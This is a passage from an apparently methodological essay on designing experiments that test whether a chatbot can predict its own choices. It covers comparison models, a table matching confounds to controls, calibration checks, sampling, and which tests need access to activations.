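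Finally, a comparison model that is too similar to the chatbot can hide a real advantage, as in the tests of correctness and grammar. Suppose the two models make the same choice on 95 per cent of items, and the chatbot is 10 points more accurate at predicting its own choices only on the rest. Its overall lead would be half a point. Detecting that lead would take about 47,000 items if exactly one of the two models predicted correctly on 15 per cent of them.

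The team could score only the items on which the two models choose differently, much as Ashuach and colleagues did with correctness, though this selection can put the peer at a disadvantage. (These items differ from the disputed items in McNemar's test, on which one prediction is right and the other wrong.) The team could also test an unrelated peer. If the chatbot beat the unrelated model but tied with its near-twin, the team could not tell whether the chatbot had weak self-knowledge or was only good at predicting models like itself.

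### Matching controls to confounds

The invented study asks about choices, so it needs only some of the available controls. Claims about authorship, traits or activations need others.

| Confound | Telltale sign | Control that exposes it | Case in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | One answer dominates | Score for always giving the commonest answer | Models denying authorship (Bai and colleagues) |
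| Text quality | Weak models choose stronger models' answers | Ask which answer is better | GPT-3.5 choosing rivals' answers (Davidson and colleagues) |
| Option order | Reversing the options changes the score | Average over all orders | ChatGPT's extraversion (Gupta and colleagues) |
| Generic prior | The self-description fits other models | Ask about a typical AI assistant | Predictions of sycophancy (*Strangers to Themselves*) |
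| Question difficulty | Different models fail the same questions | Predict from the question text alone | Small encoder on ParaRel (Seo and colleagues) |
| Visible text | Reports follow style, not the true setting | Vary style and setting separately | "Crazy" sentences (Song and colleagues) |
| Similarity between models | Close relatives predict equally well | Test a near-identical model | Llama 3 describing Llama 3.1 (Li and colleagues) |
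| Input features | Words alone predict the activation labels | Probe the input embeddings | Belief scores from two names (Singh and colleagues) |
| General shift towards "yes" | Unrelated answers shift too | Control questions with similar starting logits | Llama 8B's matching shifts (Hahami and colleagues) |
| Concept leakage | The name depends on a continuing injection | Stop the injection before the reply | Qwen3's later layers (Lederman and Mahowald) |
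| General anomaly | Strange prompts trigger the same report | Add trials with altered prompts | Llama 70B's false alarms (Singh and colleagues) |

### What to plan and what needs activations

The team can plan every control before collecting data, and none requires access to activations. It can balance the two options in the list of items, randomise their order, write the question about a typical assistant, and choose the peers and the evidence they will receive. It can also fix the number of items, the prompts and the margin that would count as an advantage. Deciding all this early prevents the team from choosing the comparison that makes its chatbot look best.

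The plan should also include a way to check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and includes cases with a known effect. In the invented study, the team could collect the chatbot's self-predictions twice and compare the two sets. If one set beat the other by a point, a one-point lead over the peer could also be noise. For a known effect, the team could give the chatbot an instruction that determines some of its choices and withhold it from the peer. If the chatbot did not clearly beat the peer on those items, the test would be too weak to rely on. Kaplan's method also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference, which a team needs in order to claim that two predictors are equally good.

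The team must also decide how to measure the chatbot's choices. If it sometimes chooses differently when given the same item again, a single choice is a noisy ground truth, and even perfect self-knowledge would not score 100 per cent. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the variation, but Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, a temperature of zero raises a model's average score from 67 to 75 per cent. He recommends sampling each answer several times and averaging, or using the model's probabilities where they are available. In another of his examples, taking two samples instead of one removes a third of the variance, and no number of samples can remove more than two-thirds of it.

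Measuring probabilities or logit differences requires access to the model's output scores, but not to its activations. For injected concepts, a team must be able to change the activations to stop an injection early, inject random noise or compare an injection with an altered prompt. Shuffling labels requires reading the activations, because the new labels come from them. A probe on input embeddings needs the model's embedding layer, although a separate sentence encoder can do a similar job for a closed model. Researchers can plan all these tests in advance, but often only the developer can run them on a closed model. For this reason, Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same Claude model and used open models instead.

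If the chatbot in the invented study had kept a clear lead over its peers, the team could use access to its activations to investigate why. For example, they could check whether the parts of the network that matter for choosing also matter for predicting, as Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau did with Qwen3. With a lead of only five items, the team would do better to spend the money on more items first.
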